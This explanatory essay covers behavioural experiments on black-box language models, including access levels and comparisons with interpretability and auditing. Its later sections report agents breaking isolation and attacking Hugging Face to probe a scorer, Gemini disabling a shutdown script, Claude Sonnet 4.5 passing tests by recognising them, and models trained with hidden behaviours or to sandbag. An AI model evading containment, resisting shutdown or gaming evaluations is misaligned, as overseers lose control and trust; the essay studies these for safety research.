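# Behavioural experiments as a way to understand black-box language models

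## What does it mean to study a language model as a black box?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text that could plausibly follow it. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts a very large body of writing well. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Nobody writes down the rules a finished model uses to turn a question into an answer, so anyone who wants to know why it chose one job candidate over another has to study the model to find out.

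Studying a language model as a black box means observing its inputs and outputs without looking at its internal workings. In a behavioural experiment, the researcher designs the inputs and measures the outputs. The alternative is to examine the model's weights and calculations. The choice resembles the one between psychology and neuroscience. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Psychology* that researchers have long argued over which of the two matters more. They think both approaches are valuable for language models, though their own review is about behaviour.

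### Tokens, context and sampling

A model handles text in tokens, which are short runs of characters. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) gives the example of "encoded", which might split into "en", "code" and "d". For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A full answer takes hundreds or thousands of draws.

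A model's context is everything it receives before it answers, including the question, any earlier turns of the conversation, and often instructions from the company running the service, which the user may not see. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context window (the amount of text a model can refer back to) to a working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. The model does not retain the conversation between requests. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for programmers, describes conversations with its models as stateless, so the user's software has to send the earlier turns again with each request.

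An experimenter can control a model's entire conversational past, which is convenient but can easily spoil a study. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024) presents a software package for running experiments on models and tests it with invented names. The prompts ask a model to complete fragments such as "Although Pelcra was sick", or the same fragment with the name Pelcrad. The models tended to treat names as male or female according to how they sound, much as English speakers do. The package can open a new conversation for every name or run through many names in one. In the second design, the model's earlier completions become part of the context for the next name, so a "she" written about Pelcra may affect the pronoun for Steban. Both designs are valid, but they measure different things, because only separate conversations isolate the response to each name.

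Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draws are. If the model gives token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, the probability of drawing that token at temperature *T* is

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take two tokens with scores 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the software picks the first about 73% of the time, at temperature 0.5 about 88%, and at temperature 2 about 62%. As the temperature approaches zero the higher score always wins. Hagendorff and colleagues accordingly advise researchers who need exact reproducibility to set the temperature to zero or fix the random seed. (On a hosted service even that can fail, since tiny numerical differences between runs are enough to tip a near-tie.)

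Researchers can no longer follow that advice with some newer models. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a software supplier's guide to Claude Opus 5, lists temperature among the settings that the model does not support. Braintrust, another supplier, advises its customers to send a temperature to GPT-5.1 and later models only when they have switched reasoning off, and never to the older GPT-5 models. Other settings now matter instead, and their defaults can also change between models. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that leaves out the "effort" setting, which governs how much the model reasons before answering, runs at medium effort, whereas the same request to Claude Opus 5 ran at high. A researcher who repeats an Opus 5 experiment on the new model and relies on the default both times therefore changes the effort level as well as the model.

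### The object of study is a distribution

Since the software draws its tokens at random, a single answer is a poor thing to study. What the researcher wants is the probability of each possible output *y* for a given input *x*, written P(*y* | *x*). It is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens, each one conditional on the input and on all the tokens before it:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

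This distribution belongs to one version of a model under one group of settings. Change either and there is a new distribution to study.

Most experiments measure a model's decision and ignore the exact wording. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. A rejection can be worded in countless ways, and the probability of rejection is the sum of P(*y* | *x*) over all the texts that count as one. Nobody can compute that sum, so the researcher sends the same application many times and uses the share of rejections as an estimate. A single request will most likely return a rejection whether the true probability is 0.7 or 0.99. If it is 0.7, a hundred requests give an estimate with a standard error of about five percentage points.

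Counting responses requires a rule for sorting free text into categories, and the rule can affect the result. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest telling the model to put its final answer after a fixed string, so that it can reason at length first. Forcing a one-word reply makes the sorting easy, but it may cut the reasoning short and change the behaviour under study.

### What an experiment adds

Say the model rejects an applicant who has a low income and lives in a poor postcode. Which of the two was responsible?

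The bank may have a benchmark score, which is the model's performance on a fixed collection of test cases. Perhaps the model agreed with experienced loan officers on 92% of a thousand old applications. The score is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't answer the question about this applicant, because a model that relied on income and one that relied on postcode could both score 92%.

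The bank may also have a record of the model's past decisions, which may show that applicants from this postcode fare badly. But people in poor postcodes tend to have low incomes, so it is hard to separate the effect of postcode from the effect of income by passive observation, particularly if hardly any well-paid applicants live there.

A researcher can separate the effects of income and postcode with an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of the input with the rest held fixed or randomised. She copies the application, changes only the postcode, and sends it a hundred times. Then she restores the postcode, raises the income, and sends that version a hundred times. If the model rejected the original 90 times in 100, the version with the new postcode 88 times, and the version with the higher income 12 times, then the income was responsible, and the gap between 90 and 88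 is well within chance. If each edit on its own had reduced rejections to around 12, she would conclude instead that the rejections depend on low income and poor postcode occurring together, and can't be attributed to just one of them.

Kotek and colleagues applied the same logic to real models in a study of gender bias, which Dobriban describes. They gave models the sentence "The doctor called the nurse because he was late", asked who was late, and then changed "he" to "she". The difference in the probability of the answer "nurse" measures how much the pronoun alone affects the model's answer. The researchers also swapped the positions of "doctor" and "nurse", since a model might favour whichever noun comes second. Checks like this distinguish an experiment from informal prompting, though informal prompting is often how researchers find something worth testing.

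### Three things one might know

The loan example gives us more than one kind of knowledge, and people who claim to "understand" a model do not always mean the same kind.

The most modest kind of knowledge about a model is knowledge of its output distribution, for example, that it rejects a particular application about 90% of the time. Researchers can learn this by sampling repeatedly, but only for one input at a time. An application with just twenty yes-or-no entries has over a million possible versions, even if the phrasing stays the same. Researchers can sample only a small fraction of them, and need some reason to believe that the model responds similarly to the rest.

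The reason for a model's choice, if there is one, comes from its decision structure: which parts of the input affect the choice, how strongly, and in what combination. For example, "income matters a great deal, postcode hardly at all" describes a decision structure. It summarises many output distributions, and it can be wrong because it implies predictions about applications that nobody has yet sent to the model. Most of the experiments that follow aim to find a model's decision structure.

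Two models can respond to the same inputs but compute their answers differently. Both might weigh income heavily and ignore postcode, but one might compare the income with the size of the loan while the other picks up on words typical of wealthy applicants. If every test application varies those cues together, the models' answers will look the same.

Someone who has a language model's weights can run its complete computation on any input, but a list of billions of numbers does not explain the model's behaviour. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) argued in *Machine behaviour* that, for algorithms in general, even when the source code or the model's structure is available, it may not be enough to predict the output.

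Some behavioural researchers hope to infer at least some of a model's internal workings from its outputs. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend starting with a hypothesis that a model with a certain ability or representation should respond to a specially built task in one way, and a model without it should respond in another. But the expected response may have some other cause, which is why so much of the work goes into controls. A model that has the ability may also fail the task because the question was awkwardly worded. This inference is therefore less certain than the one about income and postcode, where editing the application showed directly that income affected the decision. To conclude that the model "represents creditworthiness", researchers have to rule out other explanations for the same pattern.

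### Levels of access

How much of this a researcher can learn depends partly on what the developer lets her see. The levels of access below are listed from least to most revealing.

| Access | What the researcher sees | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model's written output for any input she sends | Counts of how often each answer comes back |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens | A reading of small shifts without hundreds of repeats |
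| Activations | The intermediate numbers the model computes for a given input | A comparison of internal states before and after an edit |
| Weights | The learned numbers that define the model | Freedom to run, alter or retrain the model, and to keep one version for good |
| Training data | The text that shaped the weights | A check on whether the model met the test material in training |

Black-box access to a language model means text-only access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls typical of most current outside evaluations. White-box access includes the model's weights and activations. Definitions of the category in between differ. Dobriban calls access "gray box" when the provider also returns the probability of an output. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, extend the middle category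 to limited views of activations and reserve "white-box" for full access, including the ability to retrain the model. They also place information about training data on a separate scale. That seems right, because a developer could describe its data to an evaluator who has only text access, and many companies publish a model's weights without its training data.

For simple questions, access to token probabilities can save a researcher many queries. In the doctor-and-nurse test, a researcher with only text must estimate the probability of "nurse" by asking repeatedly and counting how often the model gives that answer, while one with token probabilities can read it from a single query. The advantage shrinks when a model reasons before it answers. The probability of "reject" at the end of a chain of reasoning depends on that chain, which was itself sampled at random, so the researcher must still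 sample many chains to learn how the model treats the application overall.

Text-only access may not include all the text a model produces. Anthropic keeps reasoning permanently switched on in Claude Opus 5.5 but by default returns it as an empty field, so the researcher sees only what the model wrote after it finished reasoning. Experiments on such a model can still establish what influences its decisions, but the researcher should not treat the visible text as everything the model produced.

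### Where the approach came from

The idea of studying machines by their behaviour predates current chatbots. In 2019 Rahwan and 22 co-authors from fields including computer science, economics, psychology and biology called in *Nature* for a science of "machine behaviour". They had in mind algorithms that rank news, set prices, trade shares, drive cars and decide on loans. Companies kept much of the code and data secret, and the public could often observe only the inputs and outputs. Most of the people who studied these systems had built them, and Rahwan and colleagues observed that engineers seldom have training in experimental method. They wanted the new field to centre on randomised experiments like those common in the behavioural sciences.

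Researchers have borrowed a framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour. He held that a full explanation of a behaviour covers its mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolution. Experiments on a finished language model mainly help explain a behaviour's mechanism, especially what triggers it. We need other evidence to explain how training produced the behaviour and which commercial pressures make it persist.

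Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied the idea to language models in a short essay, *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (Buck, 2022). He compared research on models' internals to neuroscience and argued that more people should try the equivalent of psychology. He suggested spending a lot of time with the models, running specific tests, and altering a text to see how the predictions change. In the comments, he gave the example of asking how much less reliably a model repeats a name that appeared 100 tokens earlier than one that appeared 50 tokens earlier. He was studying the internals of a small model at the time, and one of his arguments was that skilled observers would tell people like him which behaviours to explain. The essay reports no experiments and seems intended mainly to recruit people to this work.

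In their review, Hagendorff and colleagues named this work machine psychology and brought to it methods from laboratory studies of people. They also warned against copying those studies too closely. Classic psychology tests appear all over the internet, so they were probably in a model's training data, and a researcher who reuses the original wording may be measuring recall. They recommend new wordings, new characters and many variants of each task.

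Some researchers prompt a model to answer as various kinds of people would, and use it in place of human participants in surveys or experiments. They are studying a human population, so the model's answers are useful only so far as they match what those people would have said. Machine psychology studies the model itself, so an answer unlike a human's is still a finding. In the experiment with invented names, a model writes "she" more readily after Pelcra than after Pelcrad, which is a fact about the model whatever English speakers do. Learning what English speakers do requires asking them, as Cassidy and colleagues did in 1999.

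## Why not look inside the model instead?

In principle, researchers can study a language model's internals far more closely than anyone can study a living brain. Someone with the weights can record every number the model computes, change any of them, and rerun the same input as often as they like. So it may seem odd for a bank to investigate why its model rejected an applicant only by editing the application and counting how often it is rejected.

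Most people who want to understand the strongest models can't get the weights, so experiments on inputs and outputs are close to their only option. Developers have the weights, however, and in 2026 some began to give selected outsiders a closer look. The case for behavioural experiments therefore also depends on how much people can learn by looking inside a model.

### Who can see what

A journalist, a university researcher or a bank using a closed model can usually only send it text and read its replies. Outsiders can examine the internals of open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, because the developers publish the weights, and most academic research on internals uses such models. But what researchers find inside Llama may not hold for Claude or GPT.

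Evaluators who work with a developer's permission can get further. One example is the investigation of the breach at Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents (language models that act in a loop and use software tools) on a collection of hacking exercises. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

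OpenAI then let three outside researchers study what the agents had done, on terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and had seven agreed questions to answer. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned remedies were out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms.

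The three researchers saw material that outsiders almost never see, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. But Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers could not query the main model involved in the breach, so they could read what it had written during the attack but couldn't change the situation and see what it would do instead.

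This affects the evidence available for their conclusions. METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer for their exercises worked, and less to steal the answers. The transcripts support that reading. The agents' written reasoning helps, but a model's account of its own reasons is not always accurate. A more direct test would be to give fresh copies of the agents a full description of the scorer and check whether they still attacked, which requires running the model.

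METR has since called for fuller inquiries into such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. Experiments on the model could answer the first question, but investigators would need the developer's records to answer the second. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

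Routine testing before release has had limits of its own. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, says that until recently outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argues that this is too late, since a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. It wants evaluators to work within the company with the same access as employees. (Apollo has been preparing to take on such work, so it has a stake in the argument.)

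Both leading American developers have moved some way in this direction. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

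Embedded evaluators may also be unable to publish everything they learn. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text. Whatever the final terms, readers will have to trust some conclusions whose evidence they can't inspect. By contrast, anyone with an account can repeat a behavioural experiment on a public model as long as the company keeps the model available.

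Experiments are often the only practical option for the public and for most researchers who study closed models. Developers, and the few evaluators they give access to, can also examine a model's internals. Whether they should do that instead of running experiments depends on what the tools for reading internals can do.

### Three ways to read a model's internals

A model computes its activations in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Nobody can tell by looking at these lists that they encode, for example, an applicant's postcode, so researchers need tools that translate them into something a person can understand.

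A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) uses truth as its example. The researcher runs the model on sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", records the activations at one layer, and labels each set true or false. The probe's only input is the activations, not the sentences themselves. If it can correctly classify the activations for new sentences, the activations contain some information that correlates with truth.

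Identifying what information a probe has found is harder. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on affirmative statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on negated ones, so it had not learned a general representation of truth. Later researchers have found signals that carry over better to new topics. But a probe might also succeed by detecting whether experts widely believe a statement, since they would believe nearly all the statements labelled "true". Information can also be present in a model's activations without affecting its answer.

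A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into "features" from a very long list, without the researcher having to choose a concept in advance. Researchers train it to reconstruct the activations using only a few features at a time, hoping that each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as computer code or government regulation. They then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the active features leave out some of what the model is computing.

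Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow a model's computation from input to output. They replace parts of the model with simpler components that imitate them using far fewer active numbers, called features, and then map how the features influence one another. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, and it ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The finished poem alone couldn't have shown that the model had a rhyme ready before it started the line.

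Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are therefore successes, and even in those the tracing captured only part of what the model did. The prompts were short, yet one could take a person hours to interpret. Many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer, so tracing the whole path to a loan rejection would take much more work.

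### Why full access has not been enough

Developers have their models' weights and training data, plenty of computing power, and specialists in the subject. They still lack good explanations of their models, which suggests that access is not the main obstacle.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explaining why it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. Most existing methods struggled with the behaviour it now cared about, such as long chains of reasoning and tool use in large models. Networks can also compensate for damage. If a researcher disables one component and others take over its job, the output may barely change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the component did nothing.

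The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It expected a classifier built from their features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong. It still found the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model has information about a particular person or place. The team does not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time and money. It now recommends picking a concrete problem and trying the simplest methods first, including prompting.

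An interpretability team with full access to its company's model still used a behavioural experiment to find out why the model sometimes resisted shutdown. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it could finish them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after a request to allow the shutdown. White-box methods were expensive to use on so large a model, so the researchers read its reasoning and hypothesised that it was confused by the instructions to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they edited the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time, which pointed to confusion rather than a drive for self-preservation.

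Complete access to a system's internals can still mislead researchers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They could record the state of every transistor and repeat any experiment exactly. They treated three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as the chip's behaviours. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one of the games from starting. These transistors aren't specific to that game. They carry out basic operations that it happens to need at a point where the other games don't. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might wrongly conclude that the disabled parts were dedicated to a single behaviour.

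Because engineers designed the chip, Jonas and Kording knew what a correct explanation would look like, and they could see that their methods had found real patterns without recovering how it worked. Researchers have no known design to check explanations against for a language model. Still, the study is less damaging to interpretability than it may appear, because researchers now have tools made for neural networks and can test a proposed explanation by predicting what will happen when they alter features, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the rhyme. The study also gives no reason to prefer behaviour as a source of knowledge about mechanism, since you would learn even less about how a chip adds two numbers by watching someone play Donkey Kong.

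Friedman and Duede make a more direct case for behaviour. They criticise researchers who look for beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. These researchers list what a belief should do, such as track the truth and guide action, and then search the activations for something that fits. Friedman and Duede object that several different mental states may fit the same list.

Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A lawyer may proceed on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states would guide what she says in court. To tell them apart, we would have to see how she acts elsewhere, because acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief should stay the same across settings and change with the evidence. Similarly, a signal for "true" that a probe finds in a model's activations could reflect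 either state. To find out which, a researcher has to vary the stakes and the evidence and see how the model responds.

The rhyming experiments raise a similar difficulty. The philosopher Williams notes that when a model has settled on one rhyme, an alternative can still influence the line it writes, and takes this as evidence that the model lacks the commitment we expect of an intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second option open when they plan, and we don't conclude that they have no intentions. The two sides agree on what happened inside the model but disagree on whether it counts as an intention. Friedman and Duede think that to settle the question, we would need to see how the model acts in a richer setting with several goals.

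The argument for studying behaviour first draws on a critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone would arrive at the idea of flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. A biologist has to know that birds fly by flapping their wings before she can ask what feathers contribute.

Goldstein and Levinstein, whom Friedman and Duede quote, think by contrast that internal evidence should count for more with language models than with people, because we have limited evidence of the models' behaviour and perfect access to their internals. The argument from belief and acceptance applies mainly to everyday psychological words. A narrower claim, such as that a certain feature makes the word "rabbit" more likely, doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a courtroom. Researchers can also vary the context and record the activations in the same study. Friedman and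 Duede would welcome that, since they want to combine the two kinds of evidence, but they object to treating internals as the larger part of the answer.

### What outsiders miss

Casper and colleagues argued the opposite in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which concerns audits that look for serious faults nobody has seen yet. An auditor with text-only access has to guess which inputs might reveal a fault. With the weights, she can calculate how changes to each part of an input would affect the output, and so search for harmful prompts far more efficiently. She can also retrain the model briefly to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues would also give auditors documents and training data, since these can point to problems that aren't obvious from the outputs or the weights.

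Rare faults are a strong argument for looking inside the model. If a model behaves strangely on only a handful of the million or so versions of a loan application, an outsider could run thousands of careful tests and never find out. The argument is weaker when the researcher already knows which input she wants to study. For example, she can test whether postcode affects rejections by changing only the postcode and comparing the model's decisions.

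Looking inside a model can also make a test useful again after it has stopped working. Google DeepMind cites a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing tests for harmful or deceptive behaviour, an unexpected drop from earlier results. It had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector, in this case a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising that a situation is a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

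An outsider could have tried to write more realistic tests, but she couldn't have made this edit. The researchers still learned the result from behaviour, by counting how often the model misbehaved with and without the edit. They didn't need a detailed account of how the model recognises a test. Their best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the features from sparse autoencoders did no better. It is hard to be sure that subtracting a vector removes the model's recognition of tests and changes nothing else about its behaviour, so the 8% is best read as evidence that the original 0% was misleading.

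### Comparing the two approaches directly

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison so far of the two approaches on the same problem. In *AuditBench*, they built 56 models with hidden behaviours and measured how often an automated investigator could find those behaviours with different tools.

The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours. One always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only praise to people who work at Anthropic. There are four versions for each behaviour, because the researchers varied how they trained it in and how strongly the model resists disclosing it. The models seldom disclose their behaviour when asked directly.

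The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the instructions that come before the conversation. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a separate model, acting as judge, rated any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

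| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate | What the tool requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% | Ordinary chat |
| Ready-made transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% | Conversations of several turns |
| Text completion with machine-written prompts | 58.0% | Input without the chat format |
| User sampling with machine-written prompts | 53.2% | Control over whose turn the model writes |
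| Prefilling with machine-written prompts | 51.6% | Control over the start of the model's reply |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% | Changes to the activations |

The three best tools all count as black-box because they return only text. In text completion, the investigator gives the target a fragment of plain text to continue, outside any conversation. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first few words of the target's answer. These tools can bring out things that don't show up when the model replies as an assistant. For example, the models that favour Anthropic's staff tended to invent users who said they worked there. The investigator noticed this, tested how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. With chat alone, the investigator rarely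 found the behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped.

However, someone using a chat window can't do any of these three things, and a developer's programming interface may not allow them either. For a typical outsider studying a closed model, 35.5% is the more relevant figure. Control over the input format doesn't reveal a model's internals, but the developer can still withhold it.

The right kind of access was not enough either. When the investigator had to write its own inputs for the three tools, it did no better than with chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have used text completion, it never did. The large gains came when another model wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the results, so having many different inputs helped more than the method of sending them.

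The white-box tools gave mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On some others they made almost no difference, and on the models that resisted confession most strongly they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Honesty steering, which pushes the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers, was harmful overall. It often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then wasted effort following up.

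Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some of the target models are sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. On one version of these models, the investigator found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. When given a list of active features, many of which concerned regulation and criticism of government, it asked the model about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. Two of the black-box tools reached 15 of 16 on the same model, so the behaviour could also be found without looking inside it.

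These results may not hold for interpretability in general, partly because the investigator was a fairly small model that often failed to interpret useful evidence. When the target was a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about code. A human expert might have made the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that their main results used a single base model and that the tools could improve with more work.

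On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The targets are also artificial. The researchers trained one narrow behaviour into each, which may leave traces that are easier to read than those of a fault that emerged gradually in ordinary development. This would tend to favour the white-box tools, which makes their results less encouraging. But the investigator knew it was looking for a hidden behaviour, while an outsider who tests a commercial model doesn't know whether there is one to find.

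An earlier contest between human teams had suggested the opposite. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model through an interface, failed. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

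The result of Marks and colleagues' game doesn't prove that auditors need white-box access, although it is often cited as proof. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, and it consisted of different people, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Searching the training data for suspicious documents may be a very effective way to find a hidden objective, and it doesn't require understanding activations. Only one team was limited to querying the model, so chance could also have affected the result.

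Goyal and colleagues tried to separate these factors. In three auditing tasks, they varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a detector the auditor could train. They found that the value of access depends on the task.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small classifiers for this. More access reduced the error in the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest detectors. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, and estimating an average mostly requires more cases.

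Another task was to catch a dishonest developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. With only the yes-or-no prediction, the detector did no better than guessing, however many queries it had, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. The detector improved as the auditor saw the model's raw score and then its internal layers, because a full set of activations from a different input is harder to pass off as the response to the query.

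In the third task, the auditor had to tell whether replies from four open-weight language models were lies. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Without access to internal layers, a detector trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90 on average. With access to one layer, 100 transcripts were enough for 0.92, and 3,000 gave 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing. The benefit also varied between models. The best text-only detectors scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, which left much less room for improvement on Gemma.

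These detectors were trained on one kind of lie, in which the model was instructed to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tried them on other kinds, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies where a model changed its usual answer under pressure, the detectors for Llama and Mistral performed close to chance. The detectors may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie more than lying itself. A developer who relied on such a detector would have good reason to check it against the model's behaviour in situations unlike those it was trained on.

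The study has clear limits as a guide to frontier models. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs. The auditors also worked from queries that the researchers had drawn at random or from existing transcripts. Behavioural experiments get much of their power from choosing each question in light of the last answer, which the auditors never did, so the study probably understates what an outsider can do with text alone. The bank's question about postcode is close to the fairness task, because it concerns how the model's decisions change with its inputs, and the researcher mainly needs enough well-chosen applications to send.

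## How can an experiment show which inputs move a model's choice?

A good experiment uses inputs for which rival explanations predict different outputs. Suppose an online shop has an assistant built on a language model, and the assistant tends to recommend kettles that carry a "recommended" badge. If the shop also lists its badged kettles first and sells them at low prices, the assistant could be favouring them for their badge, their position or their price. We can't tell which from a record of past recommendations.

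### Designing the test

The researcher first lists the possible explanations and works out where their predictions differ. For example, a model might choose a kettle because it has a badge or because of its position in a list. Adding a badge to the second kettle should make the model more likely to choose it if the badge matters, but should change nothing if only position matters. Lists with the badged kettle on top can't separate these explanations, because both predict the same choice.

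She then sends the same two kettles to the model with a badge on one of them and again without it. She also needs to control for their order, since some models strongly favour whichever option comes first. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of baby names. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first name in the pair 82% of the time, compared with 52% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, so they could distinguish this bias from a preference for particular names. With longer lists, researchers usually shuffle the options for every trial.

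The design also needs a placebo, an edit that should have no effect. A badge adds a line to the kettle's description, and the model might favour longer descriptions. The researcher can test this by adding a line of similar length that no shopper would care about, such as a stock number. If the stock number raises the kettle's selection rate as much as the badge does, she has no evidence that the model responds to the recommendation itself.

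### Changing one thing or many at once

Comparing two versions of the same input can measure the effect of a change more precisely than comparing different inputs. A model may choose some kettles often with or without a badge, and comparing each kettle with itself removes these differences between kettles from the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same approach for comparing two models on one set of questions. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so if the two sets of results are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them gives half the variance that independent samples would.

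A single edit to an input can change several things at once. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, describe an experiment on attitudes to immigration in which researchers varied an immigrant's ethnicity by changing his face, name and country of origin together. The results couldn't show which of these affected participants, or whether participants had inferred something else, such as his education. A researcher who changes the name on a loan application has the same problem, because a name can suggest age and class as well as sex and ethnicity.

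Changing one input while holding the others fixed shows its effect only in that setting. The badge may make the model more likely to choose a cheap kettle but have no effect on an expensive one, and a researcher who tested only cheap kettles would miss this. A factorial design tests every combination of the inputs. Badge or no badge, low or high price, and first or second place make eight versions, so the researcher can compare the badge's effect across all four combinations of price and position.

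But the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. In the hotel study described below, each hotel had seven attributes with two or three possible values each, which makes 432 possible hotels. The models chose from lists of five, so there were about 15 trillion possible lists.

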